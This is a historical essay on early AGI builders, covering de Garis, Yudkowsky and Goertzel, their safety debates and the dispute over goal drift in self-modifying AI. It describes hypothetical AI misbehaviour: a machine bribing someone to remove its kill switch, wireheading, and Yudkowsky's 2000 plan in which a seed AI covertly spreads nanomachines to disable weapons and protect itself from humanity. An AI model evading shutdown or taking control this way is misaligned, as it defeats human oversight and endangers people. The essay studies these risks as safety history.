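The war de Garis predicted also depends on slow progress. He wrote that if only a few years separated the first signs of machine intelligence from its explosive growth, political factions would have no time to form, so there would be no war between them. He expected the interval to last decades. Goertzel found a gradual takeoff reassuring, but de Garis thought it would give both sides time to arm.

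De Garis had thin evidence for the scale of the war. He drew a line through the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars and extended it to the late twenty-first century, which gave him billions of deaths. Three wars, chosen because they were the largest of their time, cannot support such a forecast. He also asked his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, but not whether they would kill over it. They usually split about evenly, which may show that the question divides people who attend such lectures.

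Other researchers were unimpressed by the war scenario. Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis* quotes Chris Malcolm dismissing it as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". Goertzel expected any future world war to be about religion, money or national pride. In a more peaceful version of the scenario, the Cosmists leave Earth. Finney (1997) noted in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines in space to leave the Earth alone for some time. De Garis answered that Terrans would never let the Cosmists go, because artilects built around a distant star could still come back.

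### Why he rejected safety proposals

In the 2001 draft, de Garis answered readers' many suggestions for keeping artilects harmless. Some proposed a kill switch, but he replied that people would be unable to destroy a network they had come to depend on, and that a clever machine might bribe someone to remove the switch, perhaps with a cure for cancer. He thought keeping artilects away from weapons would fail for a similar reason. Others suggested building in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. De Garis thought this assumed that engineers could design a brain from a blueprint, when they would have to evolve one.

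De Garis usually did not try to understand the modules he evolved, because there were too many and each was too complicated. He could observe what a circuit did but could not predict it from its structure. Testing a machine with human-level intelligence before release would not solve this problem, because the test itself might be dangerous.

In 2012 he used these arguments against the Singularity Institute, in an essay summarised in 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012). He thought it naive to believe people could design a machine that would stay friendly through every later change it made to itself. He argued that cosmic rays might alter its tiny circuits and so change its goals. He also thought the Institute's work was pointless because Terran politicians would ban artilects whatever it said. 33rd Square found this last argument the weakest, since governments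 have rarely contained a technology for long. The cosmic ray argument is not strong either, because engineers already use error-correcting codes to repair flipped bits.

His point about complexity is more serious, but it applies to machines that people breed without understanding them. A safety advocate could reply that nobody should build an artilect that way. De Garis's answer was that no other method could cope with a quadrillion connections. His evidence was limited, since his own method had so far produced small circuits and no brain. Still, the belief shaped his response to every proposal. He thought no design could be made safe and the only choice was whether to build artilects at all, so he always treated danger as a reason to warn the public rather than to change the design.

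### Why he kept building

De Garis had several reasons to continue building artificial brains. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he asked whether the work should stop and answered "I think not", because for about 30 years artificial brains would be too useful to suppress. He also believed that others would succeed if he failed. And he wanted artilects to exist. He compared banning them to a visitor altering the Earth's bacteria three billion years ago so that they could never evolve into anything larger. That change would have left many bacteria better off, but Beethoven would never have existed.

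De Garis admitted his unease, telling Goertzel, "I feel I am part of the problem." His second wife's mother had died at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that he might go down in history as the "father of gigadeath." He believed that brain builders, who would see the danger first, had a duty to warn everyone else while there was time. He wrote that many of the physicists who built nuclear bombs had doubts only afterwards.

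Critics often called him a hypocrite for continuing work whose result he feared. Yudkowsky, who also came to fear what he had planned to build, did put off writing the code. De Garis told his critics that he was ultimately a Cosmist and that only a police state could end the research. The claim about a police state may be true, but it doesn't explain why he should help. He also claimed to have largely pioneered the field, so his leaving might have delayed it by years and given the public more of the time he said it needed.

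De Garis's forecast makes the objection stronger. He wanted humanity to decide whether to continue once artificial brains threatened to become much smarter than people. By then, he predicted, brain building would be the world's largest industry, and the American and Chinese militaries would be competing to lead it. He was therefore proposing to put off the decision until stopping would be hardest, while hoping for national brain projects with budgets in the billions. The closest he came to an answer was that the debate should start early, but he did not explain how it would overcome the industry and the two militaries.

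He also asked himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions of people would die as a result. Part of him would go ahead, but another part found the idea repulsive, and he concluded that he would have to "learn to live with this horrific moral dilemma".

A sympathetic reader told de Garis that too many horror stories might turn the public against his research and get it banned. He called this good advice and said he would watch public opinion and, if it became too negative, "tone down a bit - perhaps". So he was prepared to soften his own warnings to protect the work, even though he justified the work partly by giving them.

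## The Singularity Institute: from planning to write the code to "I'm not ready"

Unlike de Garis, who kept building what he feared, Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped. He had founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a seed AI, and for its first two years he meant to do so as soon as he could. Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the nonprofit with him and supported it with their own money.

### What the institute was to build

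Yudkowsky started working on a design before the institute existed. In September 1998 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, then about half finished, with the alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" (a Power was a superintelligence). The following June a reader asked him whether he had started building "this beast". Yudkowsky answered that he first needed much more computing power, volunteer programmers, and a new programming language.

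Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned these needs into a schedule that aimed for 2010 and preferably 2005. The language, Flare, would store programs and data in a single format that other programs could easily label and rewrite. Volunteers and companies would then develop Aicore, a free toolkit for building AI out of modules. Each module would represent one subject, such as cash flow, notice simple facts about it, work out how those facts related to a goal, and invent something that met the goal. Yudkowsky cared most about a module for program code. An AI that understood code could help human programmers straight away, which would create an industry around it, and could later improve itself. Once it could rewrite its own program, the institute would assemble the final seed AI, Elisson, and quietly rent a supercomputer to run it.

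Yudkowsky hoped to release the first version of Flare within a year and to have an Aicore that did something impressive in two or three. He expected few users before the fourth year, which left six years for everything else. He called these dates "wild guesses". He budgeted about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, enough for one programmer to work on Flare while he worked on Aicore. *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives a hoped-for timeline in which the institute borrows the planet's spare computing power in July 2007 and issues a press release full of technobabble that avoids the word "Singularity".

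Much of this was obsolete within months. Yudkowsky came to think that better theory would let a small private team build the seed AI directly, without an industry behind it. In April 2001 he told impatient volunteers that Flare could not start without a full-time leader, and that he had been too busy with Friendly AI. The institute found a leader, Dmitriy Myshkin, and Yudkowsky announced Flare's launch that July in *Fwd* (2001). The AI itself would be a closed project, because he thought everyone on the team would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding".

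In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed what the team would have to achieve. The AI's parts would first have to work separately, then together produce one thought that the programmers had "choreographed" in advance. Later the programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again in a simulated world where the idea was useful. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe only after it had passed several such tests. The tests were specific enough that a team would have known if it had failed them, and Goertzel had offered nothing so specific for Webmind. But the institute had not begun building the AI by 2004, and Yudkowsky never found out whether his design could pass them.

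Yudkowsky did not expect the project to produce anything useful before it reached general AI. When someone asked in January 2002 what an AI company could have ready to sell after six months, he replied that it could make "a toy program that is totally off the development path to general AI". He said a real intermediate step would be a system whose modules exchanged data without doing anything interesting. Webmind had reached roughly that point a year earlier. This was one of his main reasons for choosing a nonprofit, since he expected an investor with voting control to demand something simpler. Webmind's experience with its Market Predictor suggests he was right about investors.

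### What he feared in 2000

Yudkowsky's main fear at the time was nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules. In the plan, he defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he thought nanotechnological weapons were the most likely cause. He estimated that, at the pace of research then, nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, and he expected AI around 2020. The institute therefore had to bring AI forward by ten years or more.

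He recommended choosing the action with the highest expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. A simplified version shows how much depended on his forecast. Suppose weapons will wipe out humanity with probability *d* if nobody builds an AI in time, and a hurried AI will do so with probability *q*. Then:

chance of survival without the AI = 1 − *d*

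chance of survival with it = 1 − *q*

Hurrying is worthwhile only if *q* is smaller than *d*. If *d* is 90 per cent, an AI with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone is still the better bet, but if *d* is 5 per cent, the AI has to be more than 95 per cent safe. Yudkowsky projected that the world would be destroyed without intervention, so his *d* was close to 100 per cent, and he wrote that nobody was in a position to be picky "about what kind of Singularity we get". No such weapons had appeared by 2010.

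Most of his other worries also concerned things outside the AI itself. Legislators might ban the work, in which case he thought the programmers should be ready to move to Australia or go underground. Someone might patent an algorithm the AI needed, which he called a "nightmare". Falling demand for fast computers might slow the development of chips. He asked for precautions in the AI's goals only in the later versions of Aicore, when self-improvement might begin to matter.

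He was relying heavily on those precautions, because in the last stage of the plan an AI with slightly wrong goals would have had the same tools as one with the right goals. Elisson would pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it and take over leadership of the project. It would develop nanotechnology in a small laboratory in the institute's basement, perhaps in a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread secretly around the world until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, partly to keep "the newborn Mind safe from humanity".

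### Misbehaviour as a design problem

By June 2001 Yudkowsky took that possibility much more seriously. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, and tried to design an AI that would act well however intelligent it became. He rejected any method that relied on keeping the AI stupid or giving it false beliefs, because neither would last as it improved. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force.

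He therefore wanted the AI to understand what its programmers were trying to achieve, even when they got it wrong. He imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and direct cars there, whichever faction had programmed it. In the same way, an AI that understood the purpose of its instructions could correct a programmer's mistake, so the mistake need not be fatal.

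Sceptics often imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do so. Yudkowsky pointed out that everyone who hears this story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly. People make that judgement with complicated mental machinery, and an AI that fully understood this machinery would not make the error. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the problem is insoluble in principle, but in practice the programmers would still have to get that understanding into the machine. If they made a mistake in the part that corrects errors, there might be nothing left to correct that mistake.

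Yudkowsky treated these dangers much as an engineer treats faults. He named particular failures, such as a "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve, and wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success. His safeguards included layered detection of mistakes, injunctions against certain actions, and a "flight recorder" in the hardware. He judged both government regulation and a general agreement not to build AI harmful, and preferred selective support for Friendly projects.

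Programmers could therefore keep building. In the August 2001 milestones, Yudkowsky wrote that they could put most of the technical features into a fairly early AI and fill in the moral content later. The structure had to be complete before the AI wrote its own machine code or became very creative in thinking about itself, and the team had to be "FINISHED" with Friendly AI before a hard takeoff. If the team had not finished by then, the AI should at least have a goal of controlling its own ascent.

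The weak point was the timing, as he admitted in the same message. The team was supposed to finish the safety work before a takeoff, but it could not predict when one would happen. He thought he knew many things that would be sufficient for a takeoff, but did not know which of them were necessary. An AI might take off without an ability that humans need, so he could not rely on a missing ability to prevent a takeoff.

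### "I'm not ready"

The best-known account of why Yudkowsky stopped is his own, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), written six years later. He recalled that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw what it would have done, so far as the proposals were coherent enough to do anything. He did not explain the fault in detail, but concluded that the risk he had been willing to run would have killed him and everyone else.

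He thought "I almost destroyed the world" was too proud a description, because it made him important just when he had learned how much less able he was than the task required. He also took no comfort in the fact that he had no code to run, because he had meant to write it and run it, and only his lack of progress had made the plan harmless. He compared himself to a man who has proposed to build a gun, load it, put it to his head and pull the trigger.

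Yudkowsky concluded that he had to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet". Saying so hurt a person's standing in AGI circles, where people respected a project with programmers and gave some credit to anyone who only lacked money. Someone who said he was not ready to write code seemed no different from the billions of other people who could not build an AGI. Yudkowsky thought his colleagues recognised people who knew how to build one and people who had settled for narrow AI, but not people who were still trying to find out how. He admitted that he had shared this attitude and that it had helped keep him from stopping sooner.

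Messages from the time support part of this story. In June 2002 Yudkowsky was still defending the plan against a critic who did not trust him to build a seed AI, friendly or not. He replied that he trusted nobody's judgement either, so a Friendly AI must be "more than a proxy for the programmers". This is consistent with a change of mind later that year.

The exact date is less certain. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he finished *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his chapter for Goertzel's book, less than four months before he left his old frame of mind. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he announced a draft of the chapter on 7 April 2002. Counting from that draft puts the change in early August at the latest, which is too early to be late 2002. He may have been counting from a later revision.

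By 7 November 2002 Yudkowsky faced a different crisis, because the Atkinses could no longer afford to support the institute. His fellowship there had paid $24,000 a year, and the couple had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he had money for four more months and that if he had to take a job and work on the Singularity part-time, he would "consider this scenario a failure". He did not mention any fault in his earlier designs or any decision to stop. He described the work under way as building a movement and developing as much Friendly AI theory as possible "in advance", which is compatible with having put off the code. Because he was asking for money, he also had a strong reason not to announce that he did not know how to do the job.

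Lack of money could also explain the decision not to start coding in the winter of 2002. The institute could barely pay one researcher, let alone a team of programmers, so it gave up very little by waiting. His reasons may still have been sincere, but the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been if a funded team had been ready to start.

By the following May, Yudkowsky's language had changed. In an argument about democratic control of AI, he complained that politicians lacked the "humility, in the face of Nature" to survive the Singularity, and spoke of "predictable kills". He was writing about other people's mistakes. But the idea that Nature kills people who misjudge a problem runs through the 2008 essay, and these earlier remarks show that he did not invent it in retrospect.

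The institute's public position in 2004 was less humble. In *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, told supporters that the institute was "not yet ready to start building Friendly AI" (Emerson 2004). He said its policy was to start no project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the result would be good. But he also wrote that the theory of the AI itself was "close to completion", that the Friendliness theory had made strong progress, and that the institute was recruiting programmers. Emerson was writing to attract donors and staff, which may account for some of the optimism. Even so, the institute had only postponed the code and expected to write it fairly soon. In the essay, Yudkowsky made the change sound more sudden and complete than the bulletin suggests.

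### Did builders fear the wrong failure?

Yudkowsky thought his fellow builders could vividly imagine reading in the newspaper that a rival had beaten them, and that founders knew very well they could run out of venture capital. He doubted that a fatal mistake of their own was "real to them on quite the same level", because when he told them to work on safety first, they said that less careful projects would then win the race. He added that it was unsafe to say what other people were thinking, and that he used to give the same answer himself.

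Yudkowsky's own case supports his claim well. In the plan of 2000, he wrote that he did his best to "emotionally accept the possibility of negative outcomes", and he planned in some detail for nuclear war, hostile laws and lost funding. Eight years later he wrote that he had once believed the Singularity itself could not go wrong, and that even after he took up Friendly AI he had not felt that he could fail. The claim is also hard to test, because a person can evidently write a book about a danger without feeling it, so a builder's published worries do not show what he felt.

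The other cases give Yudkowsky's claim mixed support. Goertzel's long account of Webmind's collapse describes many money troubles but no harmful machine, as the claim would predict. Yet he had written about selfish Webminds and drifting goals while the company was still running. De Garis fits the claim less well, because he dreaded being remembered for billions of deaths and kept building anyway. But he feared a war between people after his own death, so he too may never have pictured a fatal error in his own laboratory.

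Builders may also have worried about money simply because running out of it was the most likely way for their projects to fail. Webmind and Starlab went bankrupt, while nobody had yet built a machine capable of taking over. That does not excuse the answer they gave Yudkowsky. Anyone who says that a careless rival will build AGI first has accepted that a powerful machine may arrive soon, so he cannot dismiss the danger of his own machine on the grounds that AGI is a long way off.

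### A position "never put to the test"

One commenter on the essay compared Yudkowsky to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life and then writing it down. The commenter mocked the idea that only great self-restraint kept him from writing code, and said that a position "never put to the test" cannot publicly embarrass its holder. Another doubted that Yudkowsky was close enough to a working AGI to set anything off. A third wanted a formal definition of "Friendly", or "a quantitative anything", but did not expect code.

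The first critic had found a real problem, because a brilliant designer who holds back and a poor one with nothing to offer both produce no program, and nobody can tell them apart by the lack of one. Yudkowsky's earlier record does not help his case either. He had been free to build since 2000, and by the time he stopped he had a large body of theory and a language project, but no AI.

Yudkowsky told a friendlier commenter that confidence and doubt are both easy to express in writing, and that readers should ask what he was doing. He said his past failures had raised the standard an idea had to meet before he would rely on it, and had "prevented me from writing code as yet". This answers a charge of insincerity better than a charge of inability, since someone who couldn't write the program could give the same reply.

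A better answer is that he had already conceded most of the point. He admitted inability when he wrote "I don't know how to do this yet", and in the essay he explicitly declined to present himself as someone who had nearly ended the world. The criticism applies more strongly to the 2004 bulletin, in which the institute did claim to have an almost finished design that it was too responsible to build. His warning to other builders also doesn't depend on his own skill. An engineer who has never built a bridge can still find an error in someone else's drawings, and readers can check the error for themselves.

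The demand for some kind of test was still fair. Another commenter replied that the novelist's method sounds more sensible if a bad novel could destroy the world, and indeed nobody should test a seed AI by switching it on. But a theory can be tested more safely, by checking whether its definitions are empty and whether its methods work on small artificial problems. In 2008 there was still rather little to test. Yudkowsky directed readers who wanted to know what "Friendly" meant to an earlier paper on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and to an unfinished draft on whether anyone could specify the goals of a self-modifying AI.

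Goertzel tried to calm the discussion. He wrote that trying to understand a problem before writing code was ordinary "theoretical AI research", though he doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthroughs. Yudkowsky replied that the theorists he knew of no longer intended to eventually build an AGI. Shane Legg objected that a group this cautious would probably be overtaken.

Yudkowsky hoped that his rivals would stop too. He thought there was an upper limit to how intelligent and knowledgeable a person could be and still press ahead, and that anyone able to build a dangerous AGI would probably see the danger first. He called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs". A later commenter thought this hope was weak. The commenter wrote that very able people run oil companies and may be more willing to risk other people's lives, while others work for institutions that push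 them to take such risks.

### From theory to a call for a halt

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and spent most of the following decade on the mathematics of aligning AI with human interests. This work did expose the institute to failure. In December 2020, twelve years after the argument under the essay, MIRI publicly reported limited progress on its main research programme and said its leaders were looking for more promising approaches.

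In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in a mission and strategy update that the institute had begun by trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The institute's plan of 2000 also gave another reason to hurry, the race against nanotechnology, which would have applied even without that assumption. Bourgon now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would put policy and public communication first and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

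Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That December the institute asked for money to expand its communications and governance work in 2026. In 2001 Yudkowsky had listed regulation and relinquishment as harmful policies.

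## Novamente: accepting that goals could drift and postponing the answer

Yudkowsky stopped because he did not know how to build an AI that would stay safe. Goertzel did not know either, and said so in 2002 while writing up the design of Novamente, the system he began after Webmind. He kept building anyway because he thought researchers would understand the problem properly only when they had simple AIs to experiment on.

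### A network with a pleasure node

Novamente was again a large network of nodes and links, and some of its nodes stood for feelings and goals. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) described its PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the signals that carry pleasure in the human brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of this node. An activity that brings pleasure at once may do badly later, so the system would have to learn what brought the most pleasure in the long run. In doing so, it would create many subgoals with no obvious connection to pleasure.

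The programmers decided what satisfied the node. In May 2002, the node's satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, held a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old ones that had been useful. Experiments with early prototypes had shown that the system also needed a goal of staying healthy. A young system had to know "automatically and immediately" that using up all its memory was bad, because it could not yet reason that a crash would be bad for anyone else.

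### How "friendly" could change its meaning

Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel to explain this goal system to the SL4 list. On 8 March 2002 Goertzel posted a section on Friendly AI that he had just typed for his unfinished book about Novamente. He started from Yudkowsky's plan, in which Friendliness is the top goal and the AI pursues everything else only because it serves that goal. Such an AI would rewrite itself to become more Friendly, so Yudkowsky expected each new version to be Friendly too.

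Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but Goertzel thought its network could come to closely resemble Yudkowsky's hierarchy. The programmers would constantly send activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to build links that represented its other goals as special cases of that one. If one of those goals was to learn medicine, for example, the system would look for a way to treat it as a form of maximising friendliness.

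Goertzel doubted that this would last. He thought it "almost inevitable" that the AI would at some point make a small mistake while rewriting itself and become slightly worse at judging what is friendly. It would then use its damaged judgement to plan the next rewrite, so it would aim at a slightly wrong target. Hitting that target perfectly would not bring it back to the original one, and another mistake might take it further away. He added that the AI's idea of friendliness might also drift even if every change succeeded.

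In an invented example of this, an AI judges how people feel partly from what they write to it. It replaces its language module with a faster one that is a little worse at distinguishing polite thanks from real gratitude. Its users now seem happier to it than they are, so the next version spends less effort on finding out what is bothering them, even though the AI has been trying to be friendly throughout.

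Small losses can add up. As an illustration, suppose each rewrite keeps 99.9 per cent of the goal's original meaning and the losses compound. After 1,000 rewrites, the share that remains is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. After 100 rewrites it would still be 90 per cent, so early tests could look reassuring. Nobody knows how to measure a percentage of a meaning, and the calculation also assumes that nothing ever repairs a loss.

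One protection is to give the AI a second goal of never changing its concept of friendliness. Goertzel thought this would be very hard to ensure, because the friendliness node gets its meaning from its connections to a huge number of other nodes, and a major rewrite would change many of them. The node could stay the same while its meaning changed. A much more intelligent AI might invent a way to hold the meaning steady, but perhaps only after it had drifted.

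His one suggestion was to keep the AI among people. Humans who often deal with each other tend to define their concepts in the same way, so a Novamente that lived in a community of friendly humans might keep a human idea of friendliness. He called this "not a demonstrable panacea", and his own forecast counts against it. In January 2001 he predicted that AIs would come to find each other more interesting than people, in which case they would increasingly share their concepts with each other. People who talked to such a machine every day might also move towards its idea of friendliness.

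### Could the AI notice its own mistakes?

Yudkowsky had given the core of his answer in September 2000, when someone asked who ever gets anything right the first time. He conceded that an AI project would probably make errors, but thought it could avoid irreversible ones. Programmers could correct the AI while it was stupid, and once it was smart it could recognise errors for itself. He also expected that if the AI was not yet smart enough, it would realise this and help its programmers add safeguards. In February 2002 he described how an AI could discover that its current goals were mistaken, by treating them as a probabilistic approximation of what they referred to.

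Errors would stop accumulating if the AI corrected enough of them. Suppose each rewrite adds an error of 0.1 percentage points, but the AI also finds and removes a tenth of the error that has built up. The total levels off at about 1 percentage point, where each rewrite removes as much error as it adds. About 99 per cent of the meaning then survives, whether the AI rewrites itself a thousand times or a million.

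The disagreement was therefore about whether the AI's ability to recognise a mistake would stay sound while the rest of it changed. Yudkowsky assumed the AI would keep some access to what its makers had meant and could check its current idea of friendliness against that. Goertzel feared that it would have only its current idea to go by, so if that idea were faulty, the AI would approve its own faults. He attributed to Yudkowsky the intuition that an AI skilled at modifying itself would make too few errors to drift, and wrote, "Our intuition is not so clear on this point."

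Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued again that May about whether an AI's goals would remain stable. Goertzel compared the problem to the weather, whose stability researchers had misjudged until they learned about chaos. He suspected that the real study of goal stability would not begin until there were AIs of, "say, chimp intelligence" to experiment with. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would be an intelligent being capable of making choices, and that anyone who saw a mind improving itself as random drift would overlook the forces that made it more than that. He admitted that the designers would have to create these forces because they would not appear by themselves.

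The weather is a poor comparison for a system that corrects itself. An autopilot can hold an aircraft on course through turbulence that nobody can predict in detail, but it depends on instruments that the turbulence does not alter. Yudkowsky needed a comparable check that would keep working while the AI rewrote the rest of itself, and he had not shown how to make one. Goertzel's plan to wait for experiments had a different weakness. Experiments on an AI with the intelligence of a chimpanzee could reveal crude errors, but they could not test the disputed case, in which an AI skilfully rewrites itself thousands of times.

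Yudkowsky came to treat goal drift as something to design against. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists among the requirements of Friendly AI a way to keep a chosen property constant while the goal system modifies itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he expected that a carelessly built AI would by default improve itself haphazardly. Its values might drift until it became smart enough to guarantee its own changes, and then those values would freeze forever. Goertzel had raised much the same possibility in 2002, when he warned that an AI might learn to preserve its goals too late.

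To prevent this, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive modifications. Without any correction, an AI could lose only about one part in ten billion of a goal's meaning at each rewrite if it was to keep 90 per cent after a billion rewrites. No ordinary programming is that reliable, which helps explain why he looked to mathematics.

### Abstract values at the top

In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel tried to choose goals that would be less likely to drift. He distinguished basic values, such as valuing human life, from derived values, such as a belief that abortion or capital punishment is wrong. He wrote that nearly all human cultures share the basic value but disagree widely about the rules that follow from it. He concluded that a general value is more likely than a specific one to survive self-modification.

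Goertzel also relied on the dual network, a hierarchy of concepts he had proposed in his books of the 1990s, in which the more abstract concepts sit higher and largely control those below. He believed complex minds naturally settle into this form. Yudkowsky wanted to put kindness to humans, a fairly concrete value, at the top and derive more general values from it. Goertzel thought an AI built that way was virtually certain to overturn the arrangement as it rewrote itself. If the programmers put abstract values at the top from the beginning, the AI would have less to rearrange.

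Goertzel divided the values he wanted the AI to have into Easy and Hard. Programmers could mathematically define the Easy ones, including diversity, new patterns and the system's own health, and wire them into the PleasureNode at once. The Hard ones concerned life and happiness, which a newly built AI would have no concept of. The programmers could wait until it had formed these concepts and then connect them to pleasure. But Novamente spread each concept across many nodes, so they would have trouble finding the right ones and might distort them in the process. Goertzel preferred to have teachers train the AI by giving it pleasure when it was with living beings or happy people, until it learned to value them.

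Training would work much better if the AI could see and hear well enough to recognise happiness. Otherwise, Goertzel warned, it might reach superhuman intelligence without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy. Novamente did not have these senses in 2002, and he put off working on them for at least a couple of years because he considered this a smaller problem than the others he faced.

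Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, objected that Goertzel had confused how minds classify things with how they arrange goals. He pointed out that goals usually concern mid-level categories, the most abstract ones that a person can still picture specifically, such as "chair" rather than "furniture". He thought much of Friendliness was at that level. He also thought even abstract goals could be kept stable without great difficulty if they had known connections to concrete things and the AI kept getting feedback, even if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

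Goertzel's evidence from human cultures is weak because, as he acknowledged, people also share a biology. Parents everywhere may value children because they evolved to, rather than because the value is a general one. An AI would not have that biology to keep its basic values stable.

A more serious problem is that the values most likely to survive in Goertzel's scheme protect people least. An AI could go on valuing new patterns forever and still demolish a city to make room for a computer that finds more of them. Goertzel noted that for an AI that valued life in general, valuing human life might be a minor rule, much as valuing cows is for people. Yet earlier in the essay he had said he did not want AIs to feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep. He hoped compassion would prevent this, but compassion requires an AI to recognise happiness, which was one of the hard things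 to teach.

Goertzel wrote that nobody had an adequate conceptual, scientific or mathematical framework for estimating how likely Yudkowsky's plan was to fail under self-modification. He guessed that the probability was extremely high, whereas he thought Yudkowsky considered it fairly low. He thought his own Easy values were more likely to last and that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival", but he called it "anybody's guess" whether an AI would keep its original values.

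This admission fits poorly with his schedule. In February 2002 he had hoped to finish building and testing Novamente in one to two years if he found enough recruits. He also considered a hard takeoff plausible and noted that estimates of its length ran from minutes to years. He planned to learn about AI morality from moderately intelligent systems still below human level, so he needed time to study them before they became more capable. He did not explain in the essay how he would secure that time.

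### Director of research at the Singularity Institute

In late February 2002, in an exchange on seed AI milestones, Goertzel told Yudkowsky that the varieties of self-modification could be described mathematically, but that he would not do it that day. "Maybe next month!" he wrote. In August 2008 he announced a speculative paper on what he now called "goal drift" (Goertzel 2008). He treated each self-modification as a mapping from one set of goals to another and asked what happens when the mapping repeats many times. He represented goals that refer to themselves with hypersets, sets that can contain themselves. He drew tentative conclusions about which goals might last, but said he had not come close to proving his ideas correct.

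By then Goertzel was working with the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente LLC, jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. Goertzel became the institute's director of research, though he wrote in his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he never directed any research there except OpenCog. The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. Goertzel gave up the title after the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, but he stayed on as an adviser.

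Funding OpenCog was an odd choice for an institute that had promised in 2004 not to start any dangerous project without proof that the result would be good. The "mostly harmless" remark, apparently Yudkowsky's, suggests that the institute's leaders may not have expected OpenCog to work. If so, the funding shows little about whether they thought the design would be safe if it succeeded.

### The "Scary Idea"

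Goertzel wrote the essay after readers of his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. One compared it to committing the Holocaust. "Scary Idea" was his name for the institute's belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without such a proof, or something close to it, will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could end the human race but did not accept that this was likely.

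Goertzel could not find a clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly. Human values are also fragile, so an AGI that started with roughly human values would probably move away from them quickly. It would then be fairly likely to go through a hard takeoff, which would end badly unless its makers had proved the design Friendly. Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He was much less convinced by the rest, and wrote that he had seen no careful logical arguments for it.

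Yet in his own draft of March 2002 he had argued for something close to the claim about fragile values, without saying that they would change quickly. By 2010 he was much calmer about values changing. He wrote that human values had always evolved, would go on evolving alongside AGI, and were fairly robust. He also wrote that he had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI was to end well. In 2002 he had guessed that Yudkowsky's safeguard was extremely likely to fail, and he did not explain in the 2010 essay why he had become less pessimistic.

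He argued mostly against the demand for proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising. It also needs a precise definition of friendliness, but human values are vague and changeable. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic computers would be partly unpredictable. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might lead to provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

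Goertzel wanted to build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour, and use the results to develop a theory of AGI ethics. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technology. The plan depends on the early systems not taking off before anyone has studied them. He thought a takeoff very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. The plan also depends on people being able to stop, but near the end of the essay he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

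He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs, and about the harm delay would do. He thought advanced AGI could cure disease and extend life, so he said that anyone who held it back over speculative fears was "killing my grandma". Delay does do harm, but whether that harm outweighs the risk depends on how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and he had just said that he could not estimate this.

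### Improving the odds without a guarantee

Two publications from early 2012 show how Goertzel meant to proceed without a proof. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) called guaranteed Friendliness unachievable and looked for ways to make Friendliness significantly more likely than not. Several of their nine methods bear directly on drift: stable, hierarchical goal systems, ethical teaching suited to the AGI's stage of development, and a slow start to self-improvement with close human involvement. The call for human involvement developed Goertzel's 2002 suggestion that human company might keep an AI's concepts stable.

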